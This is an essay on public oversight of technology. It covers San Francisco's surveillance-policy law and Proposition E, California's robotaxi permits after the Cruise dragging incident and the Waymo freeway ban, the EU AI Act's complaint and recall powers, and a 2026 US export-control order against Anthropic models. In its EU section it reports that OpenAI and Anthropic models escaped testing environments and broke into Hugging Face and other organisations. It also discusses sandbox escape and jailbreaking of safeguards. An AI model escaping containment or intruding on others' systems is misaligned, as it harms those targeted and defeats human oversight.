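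San Francisco's law let city departments keep using surveillance technology they already owned until the Board of Supervisors decided on a policy for it. Departments had to propose these policies by December 2019, and the Board adopted its first one in July 2021. By August 2024 the city had 53 policies, but 31 technologies that predated the law still had none, and 22 of those belonged to the police. Secure Justice, an advocacy group, complained about the missing policies in June 2023 and started legal action a year later.

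In March 2024 the city's voters extended the same leniency to new police technology by approving Proposition E. The police can now install public surveillance cameras with only the police chief's authorisation, and can use drones in vehicle pursuits, possibly with facial recognition, without a policy from the Board. The San Francisco Administrative Code lets them use other new technologies for a year before they must submit a policy. They may then carry on unless a majority of the Board passes an ordinance disapproving the policy, which the mayor can veto. Previously, the police needed a majority of the Board to approve their use of a new technology before they could start.

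Proposition E makes it harder to equate council approval with public control, because the public itself voted to weaken council approval. Voters were entitled to do so, but they were deciding on a general rule about police efficiency and had no impact report on the technology the police might buy next.

State law had already removed the sheriff and district attorney from the Board's control, because it bars cities from obstructing their investigations. The two offices have certified 48 technologies as exempt, and both have facial recognition software. San Francisco is well known for banning its departments from using facial recognition, but the ban never covered everyone who might use it on residents.

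An approved policy can protect a practice that residents dislike. San Francisco's police keep license plate photographs longer than other Bay Area forces do. *Mayor's 'strong' policies leave police with Flock photos longer* (Solinsky Duryea, 2026) reports that the police say a 2023 ordinance leaves them no choice, although the supervisors who approved the ordinance can change it. The supervisors could reconsider it when the city's Flock contract comes up for renewal in February 2027 (KQED, *As Bay Area Cities Break Up With Flock, Pushback to Surveillance Mounts*, 2026).

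### How often councils refuse

Nobody seems to keep a national count of how often councils approve, amend or refuse these requests. The cases suggest that refusal is rare. San Diego's council rejected Flock and the streetlight cameras but renewed dozens of other technologies the same night. Seattle expanded its police cameras in 2025 over the objections of more than 100 people and organisations, according to Axios' *Seattle expands real-time surveillance tools* (2025). The city's Office for Civil Rights had called the tools unproven and asked for footage to be kept for 7 to 14 days instead of up to 30.

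A high approval rate doesn't prove that a council approves proposals without scrutiny, since departments may drop or soften those they expect it to reject. But it makes the yearly reports more important, because councillors are supposed to use them to judge whether they were right to approve the technology. The San Francisco auditors looked at reports on 12 technologies. All had arrived on time, but some contained almost no information. For example, the fire department's account of its drones was "The technology has been used according to policy".

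San Jose publishes more than San Francisco about how its police surveillance technology performs. Its 2023 report on a system that detects gunshots by sound shows that 64 per cent of alerts were correct and 19 per cent were false, with most of the rest unexplained. San Francisco's police reported only how many alerts their own system had produced, so councillors there, unlike those in San Jose, can't form a view on whether the system works. San Francisco has since switched from annual reports to one every two years.

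### The case for the police

The complaint about delay is partly justified. San Francisco took two years to approve its first policy, and had one full-time employee to administer the law. But the delay had little effect on the police where they already had the equipment, because they could keep using it. The law also let them use an unapproved technology for up to seven days when someone was in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They filed six reports of such emergencies, two of them late. A department that wanted something new and had no emergency did have to wait. A one-year trial is sensible in such cases, because it would give the Board evidence that an impact report cannot. But Proposition E does not make permission lapse at the end of the year unless the Board renews it, as it could have done.

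The auditors largely agree with the critics about cost. San Francisco uses the same approval process for a device that anonymously counts park visitors as for a drone capable of facial recognition. San Jose sorts proposals by risk and sends only the riskiest to its council. San Francisco's Board of Supervisors rejected the auditors' recommendation to amend the law similarly, saying that it treats all surveillance technologies as risky for the sake of equity and consistency. San Jose's approach seems better, provided that councillors can choose to review proposals that staff have marked as low-risk.

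The claim about crime is harder to test. Binghamton's mayor, Jared Kraham, said that plate readers had been vital to hundreds of investigations, including homicides and sexual assaults. If true, that is a serious benefit, but a count of investigations does not show how many the police would have solved anyway, or how many innocent drivers they stopped. San Diego could help answer whether police would have solved the cases anyway by publishing the share of crimes its police solve before and after the shutdown.

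The city's older streetlight cameras helped solve some crimes. Police used footage from them to investigate a fatal shooting at a fried-chicken restaurant. The cameras also recorded a sheriff's deputy killing a man who was running away, and prosecutors used that footage to convict the deputy.

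## Robotaxi permits in California

Two months before San Diego's council shut off the police's plate readers, it voted unanimously to ask the state to let cities decide whether and how driverless taxis may operate, according to Voice of San Diego's *City Council Wants a Say on Waymo* (2026). The vote had no direct effect. In California, two state agencies license robotaxis, and a city can object to a licence but cannot refuse it. According to The American Bazaar (2026), Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, had reached 500,000 paid rides a week by March 2026, so the licences cover an AI product in everyday use.

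### Two permits and a narrow right to protest

The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether driverless cars may use public roads. A manufacturer must state the conditions its cars are designed for, such as the area, hours, speeds and weather. The DMV issues a permit if it receives a complete application and is satisfied that the cars pose no unreasonable risk of death or injury. The manufacturer must apply again before expanding into a new area.

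To charge passengers for driverless rides, a company also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates hired passenger transport. The company must have the DMV's permit, insure its cars and submit a passenger safety plan. The plan explains, for example, how passengers find the right car, how they reach a human during the ride, and what the company does if someone outside threatens them. The CPUC checks that the plan is complete and reasonable, but it does not set a driving standard that the cars must have met. It acknowledged this in *Resolution TL-19145* (2023), which approved an expansion by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary and rival of Waymo.

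Anyone may protest to the CPUC within 20 days of an application. Protesters can argue that the company failed to give notice, made a material error or asked for something the law does not allow. They cannot rely on policy objections alone or reopen a question the commission has already decided. The commission has decided not to share its authority over robotaxis with cities, and it treats safe driving as the DMV's responsibility. A city that thinks the cars are not ready for its streets therefore has almost no valid grounds for protest.

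### San Francisco's objections

In December 2022 Cruise applied to run paid driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. It could already offer free rides across the city and charge for them in part of it at night. The city's transport agencies and its disability office protested. Between late May and the end of 2022, people had called 911 about 92 unplanned stops by driverless cars, most of them Cruise's. Cruise cars had blocked buses and light rail, held up a fire engine on its way to an emergency and driven over a fire hose.

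The city wanted limits on Cruise rather than a ban. It wanted the CPUC to set measures of readiness and publish the results for at least 30 days before any expansion. Meanwhile, it wanted Cruise to stay out of downtown and off the roads at peak hours, and to expand its fleet only in steps.

CPUC staff ruled that this was not a proper protest and treated it as a comment. The commission still answered the city at length. It shared the concern about unplanned stops and emergency scenes, but called the incidents "anecdotes" that were not robust enough to change its conclusions. This was hard on the city, because the CPUC did not require companies to report unplanned stops, and the public could see only redacted versions of the data they did report. The commission promised to work on better reporting after it had approved the expansion.

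Los Angeles's transportation department asked for cities to have their own permitting powers. The commission said it would not delegate its authority and pointed out that cities could still enforce traffic law and local ordinances.

The commissioners approved Cruise's and Waymo's applications on 10 August 2023, by 3 votes to 1 (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares*, 2023). *California Approves Autonomous Cars Over Local Concerns* (Ionescu, 2023) reports that they first heard six and a half hours of public comment. Six days after the vote, SFMTA, SFCTA and the San Francisco Planning Department (2023) filed a motion to put Cruise's approval on hold. Safe Street Rebel, a protest group that had published instructions for disabling the cars with traffic cones, called the CPUC a "captured regulator" after the vote, Fortune (2023) reported.

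### What Cruise did not show the DMV

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian on a crossing in central San Francisco and knocked her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked hard, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was still underneath, and travelled about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour.

Cruise met the DMV and the California Highway Patrol the next day. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the video that officials saw ended when the car first stopped, and Cruise did not tell them that the car had moved again. The DMV learned about the second movement from another government agency, asked for the rest of the video and received it on 13 October. A law firm hired by Cruise later gave a milder account. It said that staff had meant to play the whole video in their meetings with regulators, but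 internet problems had probably prevented some officials from seeing all of it. It also said that Cruise's staff knew about the dragging and did not mention it.

On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and for driverless testing, with immediate effect. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gives four legal grounds:

- the cars were not safe for the public's operation
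- Cruise had misrepresented safety information
- an act or omission by Cruise had made its testing an unreasonable risk to the public
- the safety of people on the road required immediate suspension

Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver. The suspension had no end date. Cruise had five days to request a hearing, which the DMV would have had to hold within 21 days, but the suspension would have stayed in force in the meantime. Under the CPUC's rules, losing the DMV permit automatically suspended Cruise's permission to carry paying passengers. The expansion, which San Francisco had failed to prevent, had lasted 75 days.

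The second ground, misrepresentation, made the DMV's case much stronger. The safety ground was based on one unusual accident, from which the DMV concluded only that Cruise's cars "may lack the ability" to respond properly when a pedestrian is involved. Misrepresentation was easier to establish because officials could compare what they had seen on 3 October with the video they received ten days later.

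The omission also delayed the decision. Cruise's cars kept carrying passengers for three weeks after the crash, and might have continued for much longer if the other agency had not spoken to the DMV. If a regulator relies on a company's own account, a misleading account can keep the regulator from using its powers. Making concealment a reason for suspension gives the company a strong incentive to be frank. SB 53, the state's disclosure law for AI developers, also penalises misleading statements, but only with fines.

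Cruise's fines were small compared with the more than $10 billion General Motors had put into the company. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay $112,500 to the CPUC and $1.5 million to the federal road safety regulator over its reporting of the crash. It also admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report, and accepted a $500,000 fine. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to build up the business. Cruise had lost its main market and never regained its driverless permits there, though the DMV had not ordered it to close.

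San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, applauded the suspension and again asked the CPUC to reverse its approval (San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023)). The city had warned that the CPUC was approving an expansion without enough information about how the cars behaved, and that warning looks better in hindsight. But the suspension does not prove that the city was right in August, since the city had complained mostly about blocked streets and emergency scenes, and a smaller fleet might still have had this accident.

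### New rules and the freeway ban

The DMV adopted stricter rules on 28 April 2026. Manufacturers must now submit a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that their cars are safe enough for the conditions they will drive in. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, the rules also expand collision reporting, require data on miles travelled, and let the department limit a company's fleet size, locations, speeds or operation in bad weather. The department can therefore respond to a specific problem without taking every car off the road. The law firm Covington (2026) notes that the CPUC's separate requirements did not change.

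Local officials gained some powers too. When a driverless car breaks a traffic law, police can send its manufacturer a "Notice of AV Noncompliance", according to the trucking site CDLLife. Companies must answer calls from police and firefighters within 30 seconds, and emergency officials can electronically order cars to avoid an area (Zhou, 2026, *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*). The power to order cars away addresses one of San Francisco's complaints from 2023 by letting a fire chief keep robotaxis away from a fire, but the mayor still can't keep them out of downtown.

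Failures by Waymo's cars soon tested the DMV's willingness to impose narrower limits. In April 2026 the cars repeatedly drove into freeway construction zones, including five times in one day, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*. After further incidents in May, Waymo stopped using freeways, and in June it recalled 3,871 driving systems. The notice from the federal regulator, NHTSA (2026), said Waymo would update the software and could keep the cars running on ordinary streets while it prepared the update. It was Waymo's sixth recall. Another, in May, had followed cases of its cars driving into floodwater.

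Waymo returned to the freeways later in the year. On 5 November three of its cars entered a closed construction zone on Highway 101. The next day another tried to pass Highway Patrol officers who were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways starting 11 November, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety" (KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026)). The ban will last until Waymo shows it has corrected the problem. Waymo also stopped freeway rides in other states, where the DMV has no authority (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

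The DMV acted faster than it had with Cruise, and before anyone was hurt. Waymo said there had been no collisions or injuries on Highway 101. But the order did not become public until 17 November, so for almost a week Californians did not know that the state considered these cars an imminent hazard on freeways.

### San Diego asks for a say

Under the current system, local public agencies can protest a robotaxi company's application to the CPUC, as happened with Waymo's latest expansion. The DMV approved the new areas in November 2025, and Waymo applied to the CPUC in January. The commission received 29 letters of support, from groups including Mothers Against Drunk Driving and the National Federation of the Blind of California, and two protests, from San Diego's public transport authority (the Metropolitan Transit System) and its taxi committee.

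The authority feared that stalled cars would block its buses and trolleys, as it said had happened during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. It also argued that Waymo would harm the taxi trade, and that cities and counties should decide whether driverless taxis can operate there. In the CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), staff rejected these objections as outside the permitted grounds and approved the expansion on 14 August. They told the authority to raise its concerns about safe driving with the DMV and its views on local control in a separate rulemaking. Staff had asked Waymo for more information about how it protects passengers during major disruptions, but did not assess the risk to the trolleys.

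The council's resolution followed in September. In November, after the freeway ban and an incident at a trolley station, local transport officials repeated their demand, according to *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* (Murga, 2026).

### Does the permit system cost lives?

Waymo says that, over the same distance, its cars have 95 per cent fewer serious crashes and 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human-driven vehicles. If this is right, delaying their deployment leads to injuries that could have been prevented.

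Waymo's researchers get such figures by dividing the number of crashes by the miles its cars have driven with nobody at the wheel. They compare the result with a rate for human drivers, based on police crash records from the areas where Waymo operates. Because people don't report every minor crash to the police, the researchers estimate how many injuries are missing from the human figures. A higher estimate makes Waymo look safer by comparison, though this matters less for serious crashes, which rarely go unreported.

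The main problem with the crash evidence in 2023 was the small number of crashes. San Francisco had calculated that Cruise's cars were in injury crashes much more often than human drivers. The CPUC replied that the city had only six months of data, covering about 790,000 miles, and had compared city driving with a national average. The calculation seems to have been based on four crashes, or about five per million miles. With so few crashes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13 per million miles. In three of the four, another road user ran into the back of the Cruise car, and in three a safety driver was on board.

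The CPUC was right to reject that calculation, but the same data could not show that Cruise was safe. The commission still praised the company's "good safety record" and said that no reported incident had caused bodily harm. But its own appendix lists a June 2022 crash involving a Cruise car with no safety driver, after which people in both vehicles were treated for apparently minor injuries. SFMTA, the city's transport agency, had told the CPUC that the commission's confidence in Cruise's record was unfounded.

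Waymo has driven enough miles that chance is a much smaller concern, and the gap it reports is too large to be explained by a modest error in the human benchmark. But an average over all its driving can hide a specific fault, so Waymo's cars can be much safer than people overall and still be dangerous to a road crew on a closed freeway. Crash rates also leave out other harms, such as a robotaxi blocking a fire engine and making it arrive late. And as the case of Cruise showed, Waymo's good record is not evidence of how safe the next applicant will be.

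The case against delaying Waymo on ordinary streets is therefore strong, but it gives little reason to oppose permits in general. In R Street Institute's *Robotaxis Make Headway in California* (2026), Steven Greenhut complains that California's permitting is notoriously slow. The CPUC took about six weeks to approve Waymo's expansion in 2024 and eight weeks in 2025, but six and a half months in 2026. Waymo itself had waited nearly ten weeks after the DMV's approval before applying. Still, the CPUC's review is the hardest part of the process to defend, because the agency held up the service for months without examining how the cars drive or what San Diego had said about its trolleys.

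Giving every city a veto would be a poor remedy. San Diego's transport authority regulates taxis, so it has an interest in keeping out their competitors, and blind people who want to use driverless cars could lose access to them because of where they live. Waymo also warns of a patchwork of local rules. A more modest reform would let a city protest that the cars endanger its streets, railways or emergency services, and require the state to respond based on the evidence. Under such a rule, San Francisco would have had a valid protest in 2023, and Cruise would have had to answer it by producing its records of unplanned stops.

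## The European Union's AI Act: complaints, restrictions and recalls

A company can put most AI systems on the market in the European Union without prior approval, whereas Waymo needed two permits before it could charge for driverless rides in California. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans a short list of practices, sets requirements for "high-risk" systems and general-purpose models, and relies mainly on authorities to intervene after a system is on the market. It gives separate duties to a system's provider, normally the company that develops it, and its deployer, the organisation that uses it. In the invented city, the vendor would be the provider and the city would be the deployer.

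### What the Act bans and which dates moved

Eight bans have applied since February 2025, including bans on AI that manipulates people in harmful ways, exploits vulnerabilities such as disability, or gives people social scores that lead to unfair treatment. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act and added two more bans, which took effect on 2 December. They forbid systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider breaks these two bans only if the system is meant for that purpose, or if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider has not taken reasonable precautions. A general image generator with good filters can therefore stay on sale even if a few users get round the filters.

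The same amendments postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems, because the technical standards and many of the national authorities were not ready.

| Part of the Act | Original date | Date after the 2026 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| The first eight bans | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Two new bans | None | 2 December 2026 |
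| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and welfare | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already on the market by the new dates have much longer to comply. If a city buys a welfare algorithm in early 2027, the city and the vendor have until August 2030, unless somebody significantly changes the design before then. A recruitment program for private employers has no final deadline, and the vendor can keep selling new copies of the old design without meeting the requirements.

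### Most providers certify themselves

High-risk uses include deciding who is eligible for public benefits, so the invented city's program and Amsterdam's Smart Check would probably both count. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check the training data for bias, keep records and design the system so that people can oversee it. Before selling the system, the provider must also do a "conformity assessment" to check whether the system meets these requirements.

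For most uses on the Act's list, the provider does this assessment itself and signs a declaration. Of these, only biometric systems, such as facial recognition, may need an outside assessor, known as a notified body. Their providers can often avoid using one by following official standards in full. For AI in regulated products, existing product law determines who does the assessment. The 2026 amendments make clear that adding AI to a product does not by itself require the manufacturer to use a notified body.

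If a system needs an outside assessment and falls under the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces much of the Act, the Commission must delegate the assessment to a notified body. The provider pays that body directly, as companies pay their financial auditors, but the Commission can dismiss a body that does the work badly.

A provider can also decide that its system is not high-risk even though its use is on the list, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. This exemption does not apply to systems that profile people. The provider must document its reasons and enter the system in a public database. Until the 2026 amendments, the entry had to include a short summary of those reasons. Authorities can still ask for the full assessment, but an outsider who suspects that a company has wrongly exempted its system now has less information.

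The Act comes closest to requiring a licence in its rules on police use of live facial recognition. Where national law allows police to use it in public places, a judge or an independent authority must normally authorise each use in advance.

There are practical reasons for self-certification. The EU could not get standards and authorities ready in time even for this system, and a regulator that had to approve every recruitment program would have had a very long queue. The EU system is also stricter than California's SB 53, which lets developers choose their own safety thresholds. European providers assess themselves against requirements in the law, and an authority can later find that they were wrong. But the law doesn't require anyone outside the company to examine the welfare program before it starts scoring applicants.

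### What the people affected can find out, and who can press stop

Before a public body first uses a high-risk system, it must assess how the system could affect fundamental rights. The assessment covers who is likely to be affected, what could go wrong, who will oversee the system and how people can complain. The public body sends the results to the national authority but does not have to wait for approval. It also does not have to consult the people affected, whereas the Aarhus Convention would require this for a decision on a power station.

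A summary of the assessment goes into the public database, where public bodies must register the high-risk systems they use. The residents' group in the invented city could use the database to learn that the program exists and what risks the city has acknowledged. Migrants and criminal suspects can learn less from it, because systems for policing, migration and border control go into a section that only authorities can see.

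Article 86 gives individuals a right to an explanation of some decisions that organisations make using high-risk systems. Someone who is significantly affected by such a decision, and thinks it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, can ask what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. An applicant refused income support could use the answer in an appeal, but Article 86 does not itself entitle her to a new decision. Since the right depends on the system being high-risk, she probably cannot use it before December 2027.

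Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that a person can ignore or reverse their output and halt them with a "stop" button or something similar. The deployer must assign this oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. This is a useful safeguard when a caseworker feels bound to follow the score, but the person overseeing the system works for the city. She may have no reason to stop a program that is doing what the city wants, which is when the residents' group is most likely to object.

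Amsterdam did much of this voluntarily for Smart Check, and the Participation Council still could not stop the pilot.

### What a complaint can do

Under Article 85 of the *EU AI Act*, any person or organisation with grounds to think someone has broken the Act can complain to the relevant authority. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, lists consumers, companies and public interest groups among those who can use the AI Office's complaint form. Complainants need not show that the system affected them, so the two writers whom the Dutch court turned away in the SyRI case could have complained under this rule.

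The right to complain is broad, but it requires little of the authority. The authority must take complaints into account in its supervision work and handle them under its own procedures. Article 85 sets no deadline and does not oblige the authority to investigate or to explain why it has not. By contrast, when a national authority sends the AI Office a reasoned request, the Office must say within four months whether it will act and, if not, why.

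Complaints about an AI system go to the body that supervises it. The AI Office supervises most systems, such as ChatGPT, whose provider also developed the underlying model, as well as AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most of the rest. According to the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool*, complainants must give their names and contact details, and the Office will tell them if a complaint falls outside its remit.

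The form also excludes complaints about the duties of companies that develop general-purpose models. Someone could use it to complain that ChatGPT hides that it is an AI system, but not that OpenAI has failed to assess whether the model underneath could break into other people's computers. Two other European Commission channels cover these duties. The *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* is for businesses that build products on someone else's model, and the *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* lets insiders report anonymously. A company that builds a travel app on a model can therefore lodge a formal complaint about it, but a company that the model has hacked cannot, unless it also builds on a model.

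The Act gives the victim of a break-in no formal place in the process, which is hard to justify. Businesses that use a model may know more about its faults than the public does, but they depend on its developer and have a commercial reason to avoid a dispute. The victim has evidence and no commercial reason to avoid one, and can still write to the Commission or sue the developer under other laws.

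### From an alert to a recall

Only the AI Office can enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). All developers of these models must document them and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm, its developer must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026.

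The scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts, can start the process by alerting the AI Office if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. The Commission then decides whether to act. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Scientific Panel*, members serve for two years in a personal capacity, and no country can have more than three. Agence Europe's *European Commission sets up independent experts to support application of EU rules* reports that a separate Advisory Forum includes civil society groups among its 174 members. The forum advises on matters such as standards but cannot issue these alerts. The Commission can also act on its own initiative or at the request of a national authority.

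Next, the Commission can demand documents and information, and the panel can ask it to do so. The Commission must state its legal basis, its purpose, what it wants and the deadline. It can fine a company that refuses or gives misleading answers.

If the answers are not enough, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can test the model. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission require access to the model's weights, its source code and the computers it runs on, including every level of access that the company's own employees have. The Commission can also make the company switch off logging that would show what the evaluators are doing. METR, by contrast, saw what the American companies agreed to show it. The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the testing, but it must consider any contracts they have had with AI developers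 in at least the previous 12 months, which could rule out some of the few people who know how to test these models.

Article 93 contains the strongest powers. The Commission can tell a provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious systemic risk found by an evaluation, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The European Commission's *Article 93* states that the Commission "may request" these measures, but it can fine a provider that does not carry them out. The AI Office can first hold a "structured dialogue" with the company, and if the company offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that commitment binding. Such a commitment is much harder to abandon than those developers make in their own safety frameworks.

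In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. There must be a risk of serious damage and, at first sight, a breach of the Act. The Commission set out this power in its own implementing rules, which are meant to settle procedural details, so a company subject to such an order might well argue in court that only the EU's legislators could have created it.

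A recall also works better when a company runs its model on its own servers, because the company can cut off European customers within hours. Once a company has released an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, it can stop distributing the model but cannot retrieve the copies. For these models, the Commission would need the power before release, when it has the least evidence.

Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply. The company can see the documents behind the findings, with business secrets removed, and its outside lawyers and experts can normally see the full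 file. If fined, the company can appeal to the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

These are reasonable protections for a company that could lose a product or a large sum. The public has no comparable rights. Citizens cannot start any of these steps, see the file or comment on a proposed remedy. They would also struggle to challenge a decision not to act, because the EU's courts normally require individuals to show that a measure concerns them directly and individually. They can complain about a system such as a chatbot, ask their national authority to approach the Commission, or write to their member of the European Parliament. The Parliament can question the commissioners and, in an extreme case, dismiss them all.

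Staffing may limit the AI Office more than the law does. Pisonero Hernández writes in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that only 40 of its staff work on AI safety. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the group Pour Demain considered the planned numbers inadequate and recommended that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

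### The first test

The Commission first used its new powers barely two months after gaining them. In July, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic had disclosed that its own models had broken into three other organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office, which judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

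Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, did not name the companies. She said the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world and covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. One question was whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot escape. On 9 October the scientific panel held a special meeting on incidents in which developers had lost control of models.

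In early December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or slip to January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. Unlike the US government, which took Claude Fable 5 offline in June, the Commission had not restricted any model over these incidents.

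The companies may be able to argue that the Act does not apply. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. Legal experts therefore questioned in October whether the Commission could act. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

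The Act's wording supports arguments on both sides. The exemption does not cover testing in "real world conditions", and an agent inside another company's servers is plainly outside the laboratory. But the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, which does not describe an accidental escape very well. The Commission has a better argument under the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks, which expressly includes risks from a model's development. Its case would be even stronger if the company was already selling the model it tested, since the exemption is for work done before a launch.

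If the companies' reading is right, the Commission can recall a model that people are using but can do little about a more dangerous one that its developer is still testing. That would be odd for a law that treats loss of control as a systemic risk, since a model can escape during a test as well as after its release. The exemption still has a sensible purpose, because researchers need to find out whether a model is dangerous and might test less if every bad result could lead to a fine. A fair compromise would be to exempt tests whose effects stay inside the laboratory and apply the Act once a model gets into somebody else's computers.

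### How Italy stopped ChatGPT and DeepSeek

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, halted a chatbot more than three years before the Commission gained its powers. On 30 March 2023, ten days after a leak of ChatGPT users' data, it ordered OpenAI to immediately stop processing the data of people in Italy. The Garante objected that OpenAI had not properly told people how it used their data, appeared to have no legal basis for training its models on that data, and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. The Garante then set conditions for lifting the order, and the service returned on 28 April, after OpenAI published more information and gave people a way to object to the use of their data for training.

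The Garante used the same power against DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, on 30 January 2025. It had asked the companies behind the chatbot what data they collected and where they kept it. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante found this reply entirely unsatisfactory. Such an order is harder to enforce against a company that does not accept the regulator's authority. DeepSeek's app had disappeared from Italian app stores, but it still worked on phones that already had it.

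In the ChatGPT case, the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, and a court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026, almost three years after the halt had ended. An emergency order can thus achieve its purpose before any judge has examined the reasons for it. This makes it a powerful tool for the public, but a company can also lose a month's business on grounds that would not have survived in court.

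Data protection law applies to almost every chatbot, because almost all of them handle personal data. Although it was not designed for models that break into computers or help someone make a weapon, it gives ordinary people stronger rights than Article 85 does. Anyone whose data a company has misused can complain to an authority, and can go to court if the authority ignores the complaint or fails to report on its progress within three months. The EU could add the same right to the AI Act without giving anyone a veto over a model.

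Italy would find it harder to repeat its 2023 order today. OpenAI has since set up its European base in Ireland, so the Irish authority takes the lead on its handling of personal data, and the Garante can act alone only in urgent cases and for up to three months. Under the AI Act, the AI Office is almost entirely responsible for supervising ChatGPT. With one central supervisor, companies do not face 27 different readings of the law, and the Office can build up expertise that few national authorities could afford. But if an Italian authority thought that ChatGPT was breaking the Act, it would have to send the Office a reasoned request and might wait four months to learn whether the Office would act.

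## The US order that took Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew its two most capable models from all customers worldwide because of a letter from the US Commerce Department. The United States has no equivalent of the EU's AI Act, which lets the European Commission demand a recall. The department relied on export controls, which are meant to keep sensitive goods and know-how away from foreign adversaries. The controls lasted 18 days, and the government did not publish the evidence behind them.

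### The voluntary review

On 2 June President Donald Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which promised a voluntary review of powerful new models. Two months earlier Anthropic had announced that a model called Mythos was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up the review. They had to create a classified test of models' hacking abilities, which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". They also had to design a framework that would let developers ask whether a model was covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and help choose those partners.

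Tech Policy Press' *Trump signs previously shelved AI executive order* reports that some officials had earlier compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines. The executive order rejects that approach, stating that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But it leaves agencies' existing legal powers untouched, and it gives nobody a right to enforce it against the government.

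Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June, before the framework existed. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went to a small number of organisations for defensive security work. Fable 5 was for the general public and had filters to block requests for help with hacking. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says that the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and others spent thousands of hours in total helping to test those safeguards before the launch. It says none of them found a "universal jailbreak", a method of getting past the safeguards for a wide range of hacking tasks.

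### How a rule about foreigners switched the models off for everyone

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. He ordered the company not to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report.

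The letter applied inside the United States because of a rule on "deemed exports". If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign person on American soil, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country. US citizens and permanent residents do not count as foreign. On the department's reading, letting a Canadian student in Chicago use Fable 5 to proofread an essay would have been an export to Canada, and so would letting a Canadian engineer at Anthropic use the model at work.

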